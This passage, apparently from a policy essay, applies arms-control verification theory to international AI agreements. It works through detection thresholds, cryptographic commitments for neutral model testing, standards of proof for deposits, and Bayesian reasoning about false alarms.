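Better tools may not be enough, because a state can refuse to let inspectors use them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often have good reason to refuse, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side is tempted to attack.

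In their model, one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. The monitoring state rewards the other for not arming, and stops if it discovers a breach. Without inspections, such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting a secret arms program in one period, λ is the chance that the program succeeds in that period, k is its cost, and δ is the weight on the next period. The reward is limited by S, the amount the two states save by having a deal. G is how much better off the cheater would be if the program succeeded than if the deal collapsed. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

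Suppose δ is 0.9, λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The monitoring state needs at least a 16 percent chance of detecting the program. If spies and satellites give it only 10 percent, it needs inspections. If inspections raise the chance to 30 percent, a reward of about 13 is enough to prevent cheating, which leaves the monitoring state about 7 better off than if it went to war. But if the information from inspections would raise the value of war to the monitoring state by 10, it will attack instead. The other state expects this, so it refuses inspections.

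Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which other countries could count by spying. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

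According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was trying to hide weapons. This obstruction kept the inspections from reassuring anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could presume that a country is cheating if it refuses to cooperate, as nuclear inspectors may do. Such a rule would stop cheaters from stalling, but it would also condemn a country that had kept its promise and refused only because it feared spies.

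Earlier scholars often blamed domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. But Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible. A change of government might make it easier to agree on inspections, even if it also makes a rival's promise harder to trust.

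The trade-off is especially hard to avoid when a technology has both civilian and military uses, as almost all technology does to some degree. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states want to limit costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. An inspector who finds a missile silo knows what it is for, but the chips in a data center could be used to design drugs or plan an attack. Power measurements may show whether the chips are training a model or running one, but not what the model is for. To find that out, the inspector has to look more closely and will see more secrets. Banning all large data centers would avoid this problem but sacrifice their civilian benefits.

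It may be possible to test an AI model without showing it to anyone. Harack and colleagues propose that data centers produce a *cryptographic commitment* for the data they use, including models and code. The commitment is a short string that doesn't reveal the data but lets others check later that nobody has changed it. The developer would send the encrypted data to a neutral data center that both countries had built and secured together. Computers there would check the data against the commitment, run the tests and release only the results.

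Someone would still have to work out how to protect such a center from every government involved. The center also would not help find undeclared data centers, and countries might not want to reveal where their declared ones are. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear bases were, which is an encouraging precedent.

### Who decides

If a data center uses more power than expected, its operator may be hiding a training run, or its equipment may be faulty. Someone has to decide which it is before anyone can impose a penalty.

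With tied hands, the voters, allies and other onlookers who would punish the sender must decide whether it broke its promise. Few of them can judge a disputed power reading, so a leader who denies the breach may escape punishment. The best evidence may also be secret. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that when a state publishes proof of cheating, it may make the next cheater harder to catch or weaken other states' reasons to comply.

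Governments sometimes keep quiet about violations for political reasons too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper critical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations. This view has long been disputed, but the European governments that waited years to restore sanctions on Iran behaved similarly.

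When a company backs its promise with a deposit, the deposit's holder or a judge named in the contract decides whether the company broke the promise. The contract has to set a standard of proof. In the earlier example, two companies would each gain 30 by cheating. Under a loose standard, a cheater might lose its deposit 80 percent of the time and an honest company 20 percent of the time. A strict standard might lower these figures to 50 and 2 percent.

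| | Loose standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Deposit needed to deter cheating** | More than 50 | More than 62.5 |
| **Honest company's average loss** | About 10 | About 1.25 |

The strict standard requires a larger deposit but costs an honest company much less. A holder could also keep only part of the deposit when the evidence is weak. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a sender from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to prove. Voters can't adjust a political penalty as precisely.

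Who judges violations also matters. Countries may trust an international agency more than a rival's inspectors, but an agency takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national governments. It mainly refers apparent violations to other bodies, such as the UN Security Council, for enforcement. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under a council whose first members are the United States and China, so if either country were accused, it would help run the body handling its own case.

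A government may also secretly order a breach and blame a company for it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that failed to report a large violation would then come under suspicion itself.

If a finding is unclear, the first step would be to request an explanation. Inspectors could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, ask for more access than the agreement normally allows and, in extreme cases, demand that the sender switch off some or all of its data centers during the investigation. A shutdown would protect the rival from a violation at a declared site, but it could be very expensive for an honest sender.

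A rival that fears for its survival may attack before confirming that a promise has been broken. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A is secretly breaking its promise, and B will attack if that chance rises above 20 percent. A monitoring system detects 90 percent of breaches and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when there is no breach. If the system raises an alarm, the chance that A is cheating rises to 49 percent, so B attacks even though A is still slightly more likely to be innocent. If B first carried out an equally reliable, independent check and found nothing, the chance would fall to 9 percent and B would hold back.
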